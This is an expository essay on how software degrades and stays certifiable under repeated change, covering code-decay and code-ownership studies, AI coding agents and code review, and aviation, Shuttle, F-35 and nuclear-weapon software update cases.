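At IBM, Laszlo Belady and Meir Lehman studied successive releases of OS/360, the company's mainframe operating system. Each release added about the same number of modules, but the number that programmers had to alter grew exponentially. Lehman drew a set of "laws" from the histories of a few large systems like this one, which is limited evidence for calling them laws. One is that a program in use becomes less and less useful unless people keep changing it. Another is that these changes make the program more complex unless somebody works to simplify it.

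Lehman and Belady also thought that a system could become unmanageable. According to Graves, Karr and colleagues, in *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, this happens when each change causes, on average, one new fault. If each correction introduces r new faults on average, clearing 100 faults takes 100/(1 − r) corrections. That is 1,000 corrections if r is 0.9, and if r reaches 1 the work never ends. The earlier estimate that a correction has a 5% to 50% chance of adding an error is reassuring only if r stays in that range as the program ages.

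Parnas gave two causes of software's decline in *Software Aging* (1994). Owners may fail to update a program as its users' needs change, or people who do not understand the original design may change it, which he called "ignorant surgery". Such surgery adds exceptions to the design's rules, so the next programmer has to know both the rules and the exceptions. Eventually even the original designers no longer understand the program.

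In 1985 Parnas argued that software becomes reliable only through modification. This can be true even if repeated changes make code worse, because corrections can remove the faults that users encounter while making the next correction harder to get right.

### Fifteen years of changes to a telephone switch

In *Does Code Decay?* (2001), Eick, Graves and colleagues tested this on telephone switching software, the kind of program that McCarthy's group had cited as a success in the missile defence debate. The system had about 100 million lines of source code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it over about fifteen years. Eick and colleagues analysed one subsystem of about 2,500 files, to which roughly 500 people had made 130,000 edits.

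They call code decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, as measured by the cost of a change, the time it takes or the quality of the result. Code can therefore be correct and decayed at once. They found three main signs of decay:

- **Changes spread further.** The chance that a change would touch more than one file was under 2% in 1989 and over 5% in 1996.
- **The modules became entangled.** Eick and colleagues drew maps that placed two modules close together if programmers often changed them in the same piece of work. At the end of 1988 the map had two separate clusters, with centres about 6.4 times as far apart as the clusters' typical spread. A year later the figure was 3.8, and by the end of 1996 it was 3.6 and the clusters were no longer visible.
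- **Changes brought faults.** The modules with the most and largest recent changes tended to have the most faults later.

Some of the spread and entanglement may simply come from the subsystem's growth. Most of the entanglement happened in a single year, which does not fit slow, steady decay. Eick and colleagues also tried to predict how many hours a new feature would take. Features that touched more files took more work, but they had effort figures for only 54 features, and their formula explained 38% of the variation. Engineers could still add features after fifteen years, and Eick and colleagues concluded that code does decay, but that evidence of "dramatic, widespread decay is lacking".

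Graves and colleagues used the history of 80 modules in the same subsystem, up to 31 March 1994, to try to predict how many faults developers would report in each over the next two years. Developers reported more than 1,500 in all. The number of past changes predicted faults much better than the length of the code did, and adding length to the number of changes did not improve the predictions. A module whose code was on average a year older than that of a similar module had about a third fewer faults.

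Their best formula adds up a contribution from every past change:

fault potential = sum of e^(−0.75 × years since the change) × log(lines changed)

Suppose programmers have just made ten changes of 100 lines each to one module, and made ten such changes to another four years ago. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the first module scores 10 × 4.6, or 46. The second scores 46 × e^(−3), or 2.3. The formula predicts about twenty times as many faults in the first module.

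The rate at which old changes lose their influence on fault predictions is uncertain. When Graves and colleagues predicted faults for a single year, the best rate was 12 instead of 0.75, which would make a three-month-old change almost irrelevant.

These results do not prove that changes cause faults. A module might have many changes and many faults because its job is difficult, and a model that predicted the same share of faults for each module as in the past did nearly as well as some of the others. The greater weight of recent changes does suggest cause and effect, since a module's difficulty would not fade after a few years. However, a module that was changed recently will probably also be changed again.

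The study is mildly reassuring about Lehman and Belady's point of no return, because faults rose only in proportion to the number of past changes. Faults would probably have risen faster if the most heavily changed modules had been close to that point.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

A change that corrects a fault has a benefit as well as a risk. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM (not the Adams who wrote the thesis on missile defence) published a study of faults in nine of the company's products. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would occur on a single machine only once in about 5,000 years of running. Only about 2% affected users often. Because a correction can itself be faulty, Adams advised customers to install fixes in advance only for faults that were causing widespread trouble.

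Suppose a fix for a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault. The fix reduces failures on average only if the new fault would cause a failure less than once in 250 years, because 5% of one failure in 250 years is one failure in 5,000 years. An office that runs one mainframe would do better not to fix the old fault.

An airline regulator can't always follow this advice. The fleet of 6,000 aircraft in the earlier examples runs for a total of 2,000 years every year, so a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running would occur about once every two and a half years. That is one failure in 44 million hours, more than twenty times the rate that regulators accept for a catastrophic failure. If the fault could bring down an aircraft, the manufacturer has to correct it and accept the risk of the correction.

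### How many people, and which people

Graves and colleagues expected modules with many developers to contain muddled logic, but in the telephone data the number of developers did not help to predict faults. Eick and colleagues suggest that strong programming standards may have kept the styles consistent. The company had also moved from assigning developers to modules to assigning them to features, which makes the effect of ownership harder to see.

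Microsoft's data suggest the opposite. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) studied the compiled files, or binaries, that make up Windows Vista and Windows 7. It defined a minor contributor to a binary as anyone who had made less than about 5% of its changes. Wilson's 2011 review, which has the same title, reproduces the correlations between the study's measures and failures. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the binaries by a measure gave exactly the same order as ranking them by failures.

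| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contributors | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Top contributor's share of changes | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Size of the code | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Amount of code changed | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.26 |

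The last column is weak partly because users had reported few failures in Windows 7 at the time. Large binaries have more contributors and more failures anyway, so it matters more that binaries with more minor contributors still had more failures after Bird and colleagues controlled for other known influences on quality. They recommended that reviewers examine minor contributors' changes more closely, and that these contributors discuss changes with someone who knows the code before making them.

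Later studies differ on how general this link is. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, repeated the work on seven open-source Java projects, and their results cast doubt on the link. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, found the link again in four Microsoft products, this time in individual source files and directories. They objected that the open-source study had kept the 5% threshold for single files, which have far fewer contributors than a Windows binary. The objection is a good one, because anyone who touches a file with fewer than 20 changes has made more than 5% of them, so the file cannot have a minor contributor.

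A bad component might also have many contributors because many people came to fix it. Greiler and colleagues excluded bug fixes when they measured ownership and still found the correlation, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

The telephone and Windows results are still hard to reconcile. In Windows, the total number of contributors predicted failures almost as well as the number of minor ones, so the conflict doesn't seem to arise because Graves and colleagues counted everybody while Bird and colleagues counted the people who barely knew the code. The telephone study's eighty modules may have been too few to show a moderate effect. The companies' habits probably matter too. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) compared Vista with the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser and found that the effect was stronger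 in some projects than in others. Distance between colleagues seems to matter little. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues) found a negligible difference in failures between Vista components written by scattered teams and those written by teams in one place.

The evidence linking faults to frequent, recent changes is therefore stronger than the evidence linking them to many programmers. Where having many programmers does make code worse, the most likely reason is that some of them do not know the code, as Parnas thought.

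### Whether this applies to certified code

None of these studies covers certified code, which usually changes more slowly and under closer review. The telephone software is the nearest comparison, since its developers used formal inspections and regression tests. Only 15% of the faults that Graves and colleagues counted were found in the field, and the rest were found in versions still in development. A process like the one for avionics should catch more faults before release, so the number of faults per change will not carry over to certified code, though the finding that large, recent changes deserve the most suspicion probably will.

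The finding that old code has fewer faults applies less well to safety-critical and defence software. Old code in a telephone exchange has handled calls every day, and engineers have fixed what went wrong. Code for a rare emergency may be twenty years old but have hardly ever run. The Patriot missile system's software was about twenty years old when batteries began running it for days at a time.

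Slow change also makes it harder for anyone to know the code well. If a program changes once a year and engineers stay for four years, each engineer sees only about four changes. A programmer on a busy commercial project may see that many in a week. Written requirements and traceability make up for some of this. The fault counts also depend on somebody reporting a problem in the software, so they may miss faulty requirements, to which Rushby traced essentially all failures of flight software.

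### When coding agents make the changes

Many companies now use coding agents, which are AI programs that write and edit code with little supervision. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the main program. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90% were labelled as AI-written. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

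| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so the number without human review rose about ninefold.

Quality did not visibly collapse, and the share of pull requests that developers later reversed fell slightly. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They warn that such measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Counting only reversals would have made the partial change to the Patriot's clock conversion look like a success until somebody noticed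 that tracking failed.

The company is a poor model for certified code, where developers can't drop a required independent check. If agents tripled the number of changes, checkers would have to do three times the work or changes would wait, unless agents also supplied proofs that a computer could check. The extra work may be smaller for old programs. Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

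Parnas's worry about ignorant surgery also applies to agents. An agent that starts each task without any memory of earlier ones resembles a minor contributor, however much code it has written. Bird and colleagues would want reviewers to examine its changes more closely. At this company, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer. But the number of pull requests grew so much that the share with a written human comment still fell by nearly half.

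In *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, Goswami (2026) proposes giving a coding agent a record of the evidence that each change must preserve. Engineers list the properties that must still hold, called obligations, and write rules for which pieces of evidence, such as tests or proofs, together establish each one. An optimiser then finds the cheapest set of existing evidence that supports every obligation, or reports that no such set exists.

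The rules matter because some properties need several pieces of evidence at once. For example, showing that a system never carries out an invalid action requires evidence that it detects invalid actions and evidence that detection blocks them. A simpler method that recorded only which evidence supported which property picked one of the two and wrongly reported success. That method gave invalid answers on 135 of 267 artificial test tasks.

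This would automate part of an avionics developer's impact analysis, but not the hardest part, which is finding the obligations. Goswami takes the list of them as given. For the Patriot, somebody would have had to write down that both clock readings must use the same conversion. In another of Goswami's examples, a version of the game Pong broke a new rule about the ball's direction while all 21 existing tests still passed. Goswami tested the method only on small hand-made examples and artificial data, and has not yet shown that agents make better changes when they have such a record.

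## What happened to approved flight software after it was changed

The studies of code decay all used commercial programs. The only evidence on certified flight software is the histories of particular programs, which investigators usually wrote after something had gone wrong. The main exception is the Space Shuttle's software, which engineers often cite as a success.

### Thirty years of Shuttle releases

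NASA's Space Shuttle could not fly without its computers, because the pilots' controls only sent requests to the software, which moved the control surfaces. A team in Houston kept changing the main flight program from before the first launch in 1981 until the fleet's last years. Ownership of the team passed from IBM to Loral, then Lockheed Martin, and later a joint venture, but the team kept most of its records and methods.

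The figures usually quoted for the Space Shuttle's flight software come from a 1996 magazine article by the journalist Charles Fishman, *They Write the Right Stuff*. The program had about 420,000 lines, and 260 people maintained it on a budget of about $35 million a year. The last eleven versions before the article had 17 known errors in total, and the last three had one each, or about 0.002 errors per thousand lines.

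The Shuttle software team documented even small changes at length. To add GPS navigation, it altered 6,366 lines, about 1.5% of the program, and the specification for that change ran to 2,500 pages. The team also kept a history of every line and a database of every error. When someone found an error, the team asked how it had got past the earlier checks and looked for the same mistake elsewhere. A similar search might have found the places where the Patriot's programmers had not inserted the new clock conversion.

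*An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (National Research Council, 1993) puts the cost of the whole development and assurance process at about $100 million a year, or roughly $240 a year for each line of the flight program. Fishman's lower figure probably covers only the team that wrote the onboard code.

Much of the other work was on software that never flew. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) counts another 1.4 million lines that programmers used to build, test and simulate the flight program and keep track of its versions, more than three for every line on board. The ground software had to be just as good, because a flaw in it could hide an error in the flight code.

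NASA also paid for an independent check of the software. It had introduced the check partly because the commission on the 1986 Challenger accident recommended it. NASA planned to end the check by October 1992 and asked the council's committee whether it was still needed. The committee advised NASA to keep it.

Fishman counts only errors that had been found, and the Shuttle flew with some of these uncorrected. Managers could issue a waiver, which accepted a known error as a tolerable risk, so that it did not delay a flight. The National Research Council reports that the waivers on the main program for mission STS-52, in October 1992, had all been in place since an earlier mission. Three covered errors in a subdivision of the most serious grade.

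Other dangerous errors were found only later. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, collected the ones that had put crews' lives at risk. His analysis helped persuade NASA to include the software in its estimate of the chance of losing a crew. No software error killed a crew in 135 missions, but that record shows only that the chance of such a loss was below about 2.2% per mission, at 95% confidence.

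The Shuttle software is good evidence that hundreds of people can change a program for decades without errors accumulating, but not that they can do so cheaply or quickly. The telephone company in the decay studies could not have kept up its pace of change if each feature had needed a specification of thousands of pages.

### An error that earlier versions had hidden

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth, Western Australia, on autopilot. As it passed 38,000 feet, the crew saw a low-airspeed warning and the slip indicator swung fully to the right, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007).

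The aircraft then pitched up, climbed above 41,000 feet and slowed to 158 knots, which set off the stick shaker that warns of a stall. The pilots disconnected the autopilot, steadied the aircraft and returned to Perth. *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control*, a summary by the German research group RVS, reproduces the FAA's account of these events.

The trouble came from the air data inertial reference unit, which measures the aircraft's motion and airspeed for the autopilot and flight computers. The unit had spare sensors so it could keep working after one failed. One of its accelerometers failed in 2001, and the software correctly ignored it for four years. When a second accelerometer failed on the flight from Perth, the software started using the first one again.

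In *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, the computer scientists Johnson and Holloway stress that the error was in the unit's original software and that testing had not detected it. To see it, a tester would have had to fail two sensors one after the other and then check which readings the unit was using.

An invented example shows how a later version can expose an error like this. Suppose a unit has three accelerometers, A, B and C, which should all read 1.0. C failed long ago and reads 9.0, so the software keeps it on a list of sensors to ignore. When B fails too, the software chooses its sensors again, but the programmer who wrote that step forgot to make it check the list, so it averages A and C and gets 5.0.

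Another part of the program rejects any value that jumps by more than 0.5 between readings, so it discards the 5.0 and keeps the last good value, 1.0. Testers see the right answer and pass the unit.

Years later a programmer relaxes the limit on jumps, perhaps because it has been rejecting real readings in turbulence. The engineers who analyse the change trace the limit to its own requirement and tests. None of these mentions the list of failed sensors, because nobody knew that the limit was compensating for an error there. After the change, the unit reports 5.0.

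Something similar seems to have happened on the 777. According to a post in the pilots' forum thread *ADIRU failure once again?*, the ADIRU was running the fourth version of its software, and the first three had the same error, but other features had suppressed it. A forum post is poor evidence by itself, but this one fits FlightGlobal's report that the FAA then told 777 operators to reinstall old software.

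If the post is right, the older version was safer only because some of its features suppressed the error, and anyone who later changed those features could bring the problem back. The unit's fault tolerance also hid the error. A broken sensor had no visible effect for four years, so nobody had a reason to check how the software would handle the next failure.

### A change that the safety assessment did not follow: MCAS

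The best-known failure of this kind happened before the software entered service. The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which make its nose rise too readily in some manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Boeing first intended MCAS for steep turns at high speed. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed it there too.

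| | Original design | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which it acts | High | High and low |
| What starts it | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack alone |
| Largest movement at one time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees at low speed |

Dropping the g-force condition mattered as much as the larger movement. In normal flight, a broken sensor for the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) could not have started the original MCAS, because the measured g-force would have been normal. A broken sensor could start the final version, because the software read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. MCAS could also act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it, so the 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total.

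The safety assessment Boeing had given the FAA still described a movement of 0.6 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but the engineers responsible for approving the safety of the control system said they did not.

The assessment also relied on pilots to recognise and counter an unwanted movement. Pilots did so in Boeing's simulator tests, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out in 2019 that these tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor sets off.

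A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor. The FAA grounded the MAX for twenty months. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack rises. It also leaves pilots enough control to override it by pulling on the column.

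The avionics process relies on manufacturers to classify their own changes, and Boeing misjudged this one. Defenders of the process can fairly say that Boeing did not follow it, since the rules called for an up-to-date safety assessment. MCAS did what its requirements specified, so it would have passed tests against them. This is the weakness that Holloway and Graydon found, where software is changed without updating its safety assessment.

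### The Airbus A320 and standard L104

Each A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus introduced one version of the ELAC software, standard L104, as part of a programme to prevent crashes in which the crew loses control of the aircraft.

Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists L104 under flight envelope protection, the functions that keep an aircraft within safe speeds and angles. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes one such improvement, which limits how far the nose can rise after failures that used to leave the aircraft without a limit. Airbus supplied the software updates free and encouraged airlines to install them.

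On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancun to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes US accident records. Of the 124 people on board, eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, says the dive "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", when one computer takes over from the other. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* quotes the airline's fault report, which named the second ELAC as the cause. Mechanics replaced that computer and cleared the aircraft for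 service after it passed its tests.

On 28 November Airbus told airlines that L104 was vulnerable to solar flares in one type of computer, the ELAC B. Its alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), warned that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier ELAC B standards and the newer ELAC E were not affected. Airlines had to go back to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight, and European and US regulators made this compulsory the same day.

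### Going back to L103+

About 6,000 aircraft were affected, some 60% of the A320 family in service, according to Aviation Daily's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). On most of them, mechanics could load the old software into the existing computers, but about 1,000 of the oldest needed different hardware. By the next morning, American Airlines had four of its 209 affected aircraft left to change, but Avianca, with 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets until 8 December.

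The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the work takes three hours of labour and costs $255 per aircraft, excluding parts. That comes to $140,250 for the US fleet of about 550 aircraft.

Software versions L104 and L103+ can run on the same computer, so a mechanic cannot tell which is installed by looking at it. The instructions therefore required the mechanic to read the part number from each computer, load the old software into one at a time, and read the number again before moving on to the other.

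Airlines needed updated flight documents as well as different software. Airbus said it would amend the flight operations documents to match the computers now on board, because instructions written for L104 might not describe how L103+ behaves. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July 2026, gave operators seven days from its effective date to amend the flight manuals.

The July directive also kept the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft. EASA now allows airlines to fit any later standard that Airbus approves, as well as L103+. The ban has always depended on the aircraft as well as the software. Airbus's list covered aircraft with the newer engines, and older aircraft with either upturned wingtips called sharklets or a particular setting for reducing loads on the wing. Airbus did not explain the list, but a likely reason is that the worst case was structural damage,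 and how close an aircraft comes to that depends partly on its wing.

### What investigators know and what they are guessing

The NTSB was still investigating in late August 2026. In its preliminary account, it said only that Airbus had identified a concern with the ELAC software's design as a "possible contributing factor". Thales, which made the computers, examined them in France with NTSB investigators present. The NTSB also looked beyond the ELAC, sending other components to their makers and bringing in the German investigators, with the manufacturer Northrop Grumman LITEF as their adviser.

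Airbus (2025) offers solar radiation as the explanation, stating that intense radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls", but does not say that this happened on the JetBlue flight. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales. Their lawyers argue that the French notice mentions a switchover and not radiation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The two explanations do not conflict, because corrupted data in one computer could have caused the switch to the other.

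Radiation can flip a single binary digit in a computer. If the software stores a command of 2 units as 00000010 and a particle flips the seventh digit from the right, the command becomes 01000010, or 66 units. Such particles are hundreds of times more common where airliners fly than at sea level, so one would rarely strike during regression tests on the ground.

A software change can make data corruption more dangerous by removing a defence or by adding data that has none. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences. Several computers can do the same calculation and vote on the answer, and the software can keep three copies of each important value. On the landing gear of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, one of the three copies had every bit inverted. If one copy changed, the program restored it from the others.

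Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 added functions that the other computer did not cross-check, and that the software lacked enough protection for the new data, such as keeping three copies of it. He calls this a guess. If he is right, the engineers needed to check whether each new value required the same protection as the old ones. Nothing published shows whether Airbus or Thales did so.

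Airbus went back from L104 to L103+ within a month, without an agreed cause. That was reasonable because the change took little effort, L103+ had a longer record, and keeping L104 risked the loss of an aircraft. However, the quick recovery does not confirm the radiation theory, because going back would have worked just as well if L104 had a different fault that L103+ lacked.

An earlier Airbus flight-control update, for the larger A350, also caused trouble. In May 2022 EASA issued an emergency directive, reproduced by the International Federation of Airworthiness, after the A350's flight control computers wrongly treated both elevator actuators as faulty. Investigators traced this to "incorrect instructions" introduced by a new software standard. EASA warned that the crew could lose control of the elevators. This error could occur without an outside event, whereas the L104 error depended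 on one that would be hard to reproduce in a ground test.

### A fault that the regulator accepted: U14

A fault in an approved update does not always lead to a recall. The 737's flight management computer stores the planned route and guides the autopilot along it. Versions U14 and U14.1 of its software have a fault that appears after a missed approach, when the pilots abandon a landing and climb away. If the pilots then change the preprogrammed path, the autopilot can drop out of vertical navigation, the mode that follows planned altitudes, and continue in a simpler mode (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard*).

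Reports differ on when Boeing learned of the fault. American Machinist, a trade magazine, reported that Boeing found it in August 2026, the month it warned all 737 operators. The Brussels Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that one customer had told Boeing about it in November 2024. If that is right, the general warning came 21 months later. Boeing had planned a permanent fix for 2028 and says it is trying to deliver it sooner.

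The FAA held up certification of the 737 MAX 10 while it decided whether the fault was dangerous. On 2 October 2026 its review board ruled that the fault was not dangerous, because "pilots retain full control of the aircraft" and the cockpit indications are clear. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*, reports that certification could continue and that Boeing has given airlines procedures to use until the correction is ready.

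The FAA ruled on the effect of the fault and did not say that the software was correct. Under its general guidance on system safety, a slight increase in the crew's workload counts as a minor failure condition, and a significant increase as a major one. Boeing accepts that the fault increases workload. The increase comes soon after an abandoned landing, when the aircraft is low and the crew is already busy. According to the Wall Street Journal, Southwest and United did not want new aircraft with the fault.

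The ruling also depends on pilots responding correctly, as Boeing's assessment of MCAS did. There is good reason to treat the two cases differently, because pilots can see when they have lost vertical navigation, and the autopilot's simpler mode does not push the aircraft towards the ground. Still, the FAA said it would consider further action if it received new information, which airlines can provide only if crews report each occurrence.

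U14 and the Shuttle's waivers show that authorities regularly approve software with known faults. Such an approval covers the version and includes a judgement about its faults, and that judgement can also go out of date.

### The F-35's unfinished upgrades

Upgrades to the F-35 fighter's software came faster than testers could handle. The aircraft has more than eight million lines of code, according to its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Around 2018 the programme decided to release a new version about every six months to deliver improvements sooner. In the following years, the Pentagon's independent test office found that this was not working as intended, and that changes meant to add a capability or correct a fault often made the software less stable or disrupted functions that had worked before.

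The next upgrade, Technology Refresh 3, replaced the aircraft's main computers, and the software to run on them was late. From July 2023 the Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s with the upgrade, and Lockheed Martin parked them. In July 2024 the Pentagon began accepting them again with an interim version of the software that was good enough for training but not for combat.

The GAO reported in September 2025 that Lockheed Martin had delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. The larger modernisation programme that depends on the new computers was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years behind schedule, and managers had cut its scope. The Pentagon's test office wrote in its report on 2024 that the programme had not become better at meeting its schedule for developing and testing software.

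These reports describe delays and unreliable software, but do not show that upgrades made the F-35 unsafe to fly. The software for its weapons, sensors and displays changes much more often than the software that keeps it in the air. The 2024 compromise fits the definition of certification fairly well, since the armed services accepted a named version for a named use, training. But the combat version would require testers to repeat their work and pilots to learn any differences from the training version.

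### Why failures are easier to count than successes

All of these cases except the Shuttle are well known because something went wrong. Nobody publishes the number of updates that airlines installed without trouble, so we cannot tell from these cases how often a change does harm. Suppose ten approved changes to airliner software had caused serious trouble over thirty years. The rate would be 2% if manufacturers had made 500 changes in that time, but 0.1% if they had made 10,000. At the lower rate, an assessor could reasonably be 99.9% confident that a typical change would not cause serious trouble. Regulators could find the actual rate by counting the updates they approve and the ones they later withdraw.

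Some failures are also missing from the count. Investigators examined the JetBlue upset because it hurt 22 people. If everyone had been strapped in, the only record of the 100-foot drop might have been a maintenance log entry about a computer that mechanics had replaced and tested. Other flights with L104 may have had similar upsets that were never investigated. Errors like the 777's are even harder to count because a masked error leaves no trace until the masking stops.

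The cases are better evidence about how approvals fail. On the 737 MAX, people with the relevant knowledge did not pass it on to those judging the risk. On the 777, nobody knew about the error until the second sensor failed. More careful paperwork would have helped on the 737 MAX, but probably not on the 777. Engineers could only have found the 777 error by testing combinations of failures or by trying to prove that the software never uses a sensor it has rejected.

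They also show how much depends on having an older version to return to.

| Software | Could operators go back? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 777 inertial unit | Yes | Airlines reinstalled old software |
| A320 L104 | Yes, but about 1,000 aircraft needed different hardware | Most aircraft flew again within days, without L104's improvements |
| 737 MAX MCAS | No, because no earlier version of the MAX existed | The FAA grounded the type for twenty months |
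| F-35 Technology Refresh 3 | No, because the new computers needed new software | The Pentagon stopped accepting new aircraft for a year |

Going back to L103+ worked for Airbus because that version was still approved and available, and most aircraft still had computers that could run it. A manufacturer can lose that option without noticing if it replaces the computers or adds functions elsewhere in the aircraft that need the new version. L103+ was also only one version behind the faulty update. The longer a faulty update stays in service, the more the aircraft, manuals and pilot training change to match it, and the more engineers must check before they can safely undo it.

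## What the history of nuclear command software shows

American nuclear command software has a better reputation than the software of the 737 MAX or the F-35. Programmers have maintained parts of it since the 1960s, most of the people who wrote the early versions have left, and the United States has never launched a nuclear weapon by mistake. Some people conclude that software can stay certifiable through decades of changes by new staff, even when a failure could start a war.

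This section covers two kinds of software. Weapon software can arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon, or make it safe again. Command and warning software alerts leaders when an attack is under way and carries their orders to the forces. The published rules on software changes are strictest for weapon software, but the best-documented failures happened in warning software.

### How the Air Force treats a software change

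Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, amended March 2026), units may use only certified software, equipment and procedures in nuclear operations. Design certification covers the item. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center checks that the item is compatible with the weapon, the Air Force Safety Center judges whether its design is safe, and other offices approve the safety rules and technical manuals. Operational certification covers the unit, whose people must qualify for the job and pass an inspection.

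A proposed change starts with a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement. According to NPFC's *Nuclear Certification Impact Statement (NCIS)* (2018), the military's two-page description of the document, the statement describes the modification's function and gives the programme manager's view of whether it could affect certification. The offices that grant each part of the certification then decide, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF) Appendix B*. The manager therefore has less power than an aircraft manufacturer that classifies its own minor changes. But the offices still depend on the description they receive, and one as out of date as Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS would mislead them too.

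The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), known as AFMAN 91-119, sets out what evidence a software change needs. The manual is built around the "critical signal", a message or action that readies a nuclear weapon for use or makes it safe. These signals include the code that authorises use and the commands to prearm, launch, release and arm the weapon or make it safe. Each must begin with a deliberate act by an authorised person. Software that can create, alter or block these signals is "nuclear critical".

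The strictest check is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. The team must come from a different company or government organisation than the developers. It writes its own requirements and test procedures, and it looks for sabotage as well as mistakes. The team may not tell the developers its methods, and the developers may not take on a former member of the team until three years or one release cycle has passed, whichever is longer. At the end, the team compiles the source code itself and compares the result, bit for bit, with the program the developers delivered.

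When developers modify certified software that needs a cross-check, the team has to analyse both the modification and every component that exchanges data with the software. This rule guards against errors like the Patriot missile's timing error, which appeared only where other code used the new clock subroutine.

Two lighter checks cover less dangerous software. In a Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation, an independent team checks that the software meets its safety requirements, but it may use the developers' own test procedures and does not look for sabotage. In Nuclear Safety Regression Testing, the developers themselves rerun every test that involves critical signals.

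The table below applies the manual's guidelines to a hypothetical bomber in which one program sends the signal to release the weapon. The Safety Center makes the final choice in each case.

| Change | Check |
|---|---|
| New logic in the release program | Cross-check analysis, including every component that exchanges data with it |
| Same release program, built with a new compiler or moved to a new processor | Cross-check analysis, focused on the effects of the compiler or processor |
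| Same release program, rebuilt because a neighbouring program changed | Regression tests, with evidence that the result is identical to the certified version |
| New logic in the aircraft's only navigation program | Technical evaluation |
| New logic in a maintenance log that shares memory with the release program | Cross-check analysis |
| New logic in a maintenance log on another processor that sends data to the release program | Regression tests |

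The two rows about the maintenance log show how much work a partition saves.

### Rules about many changes

Some Air Force rules deal with software that changes many times. The Safety Center certifies complete releases, because two components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Units may install only the exact version the Center certified.

Developers are not allowed to release nuclear critical software by continuous delivery, the commercial practice of sending out each update as soon as it passes automated tests. They can use it for other programs in the same weapon system if those programs run in separate memory or on separate processors, and if data flows only out of the nuclear critical software.

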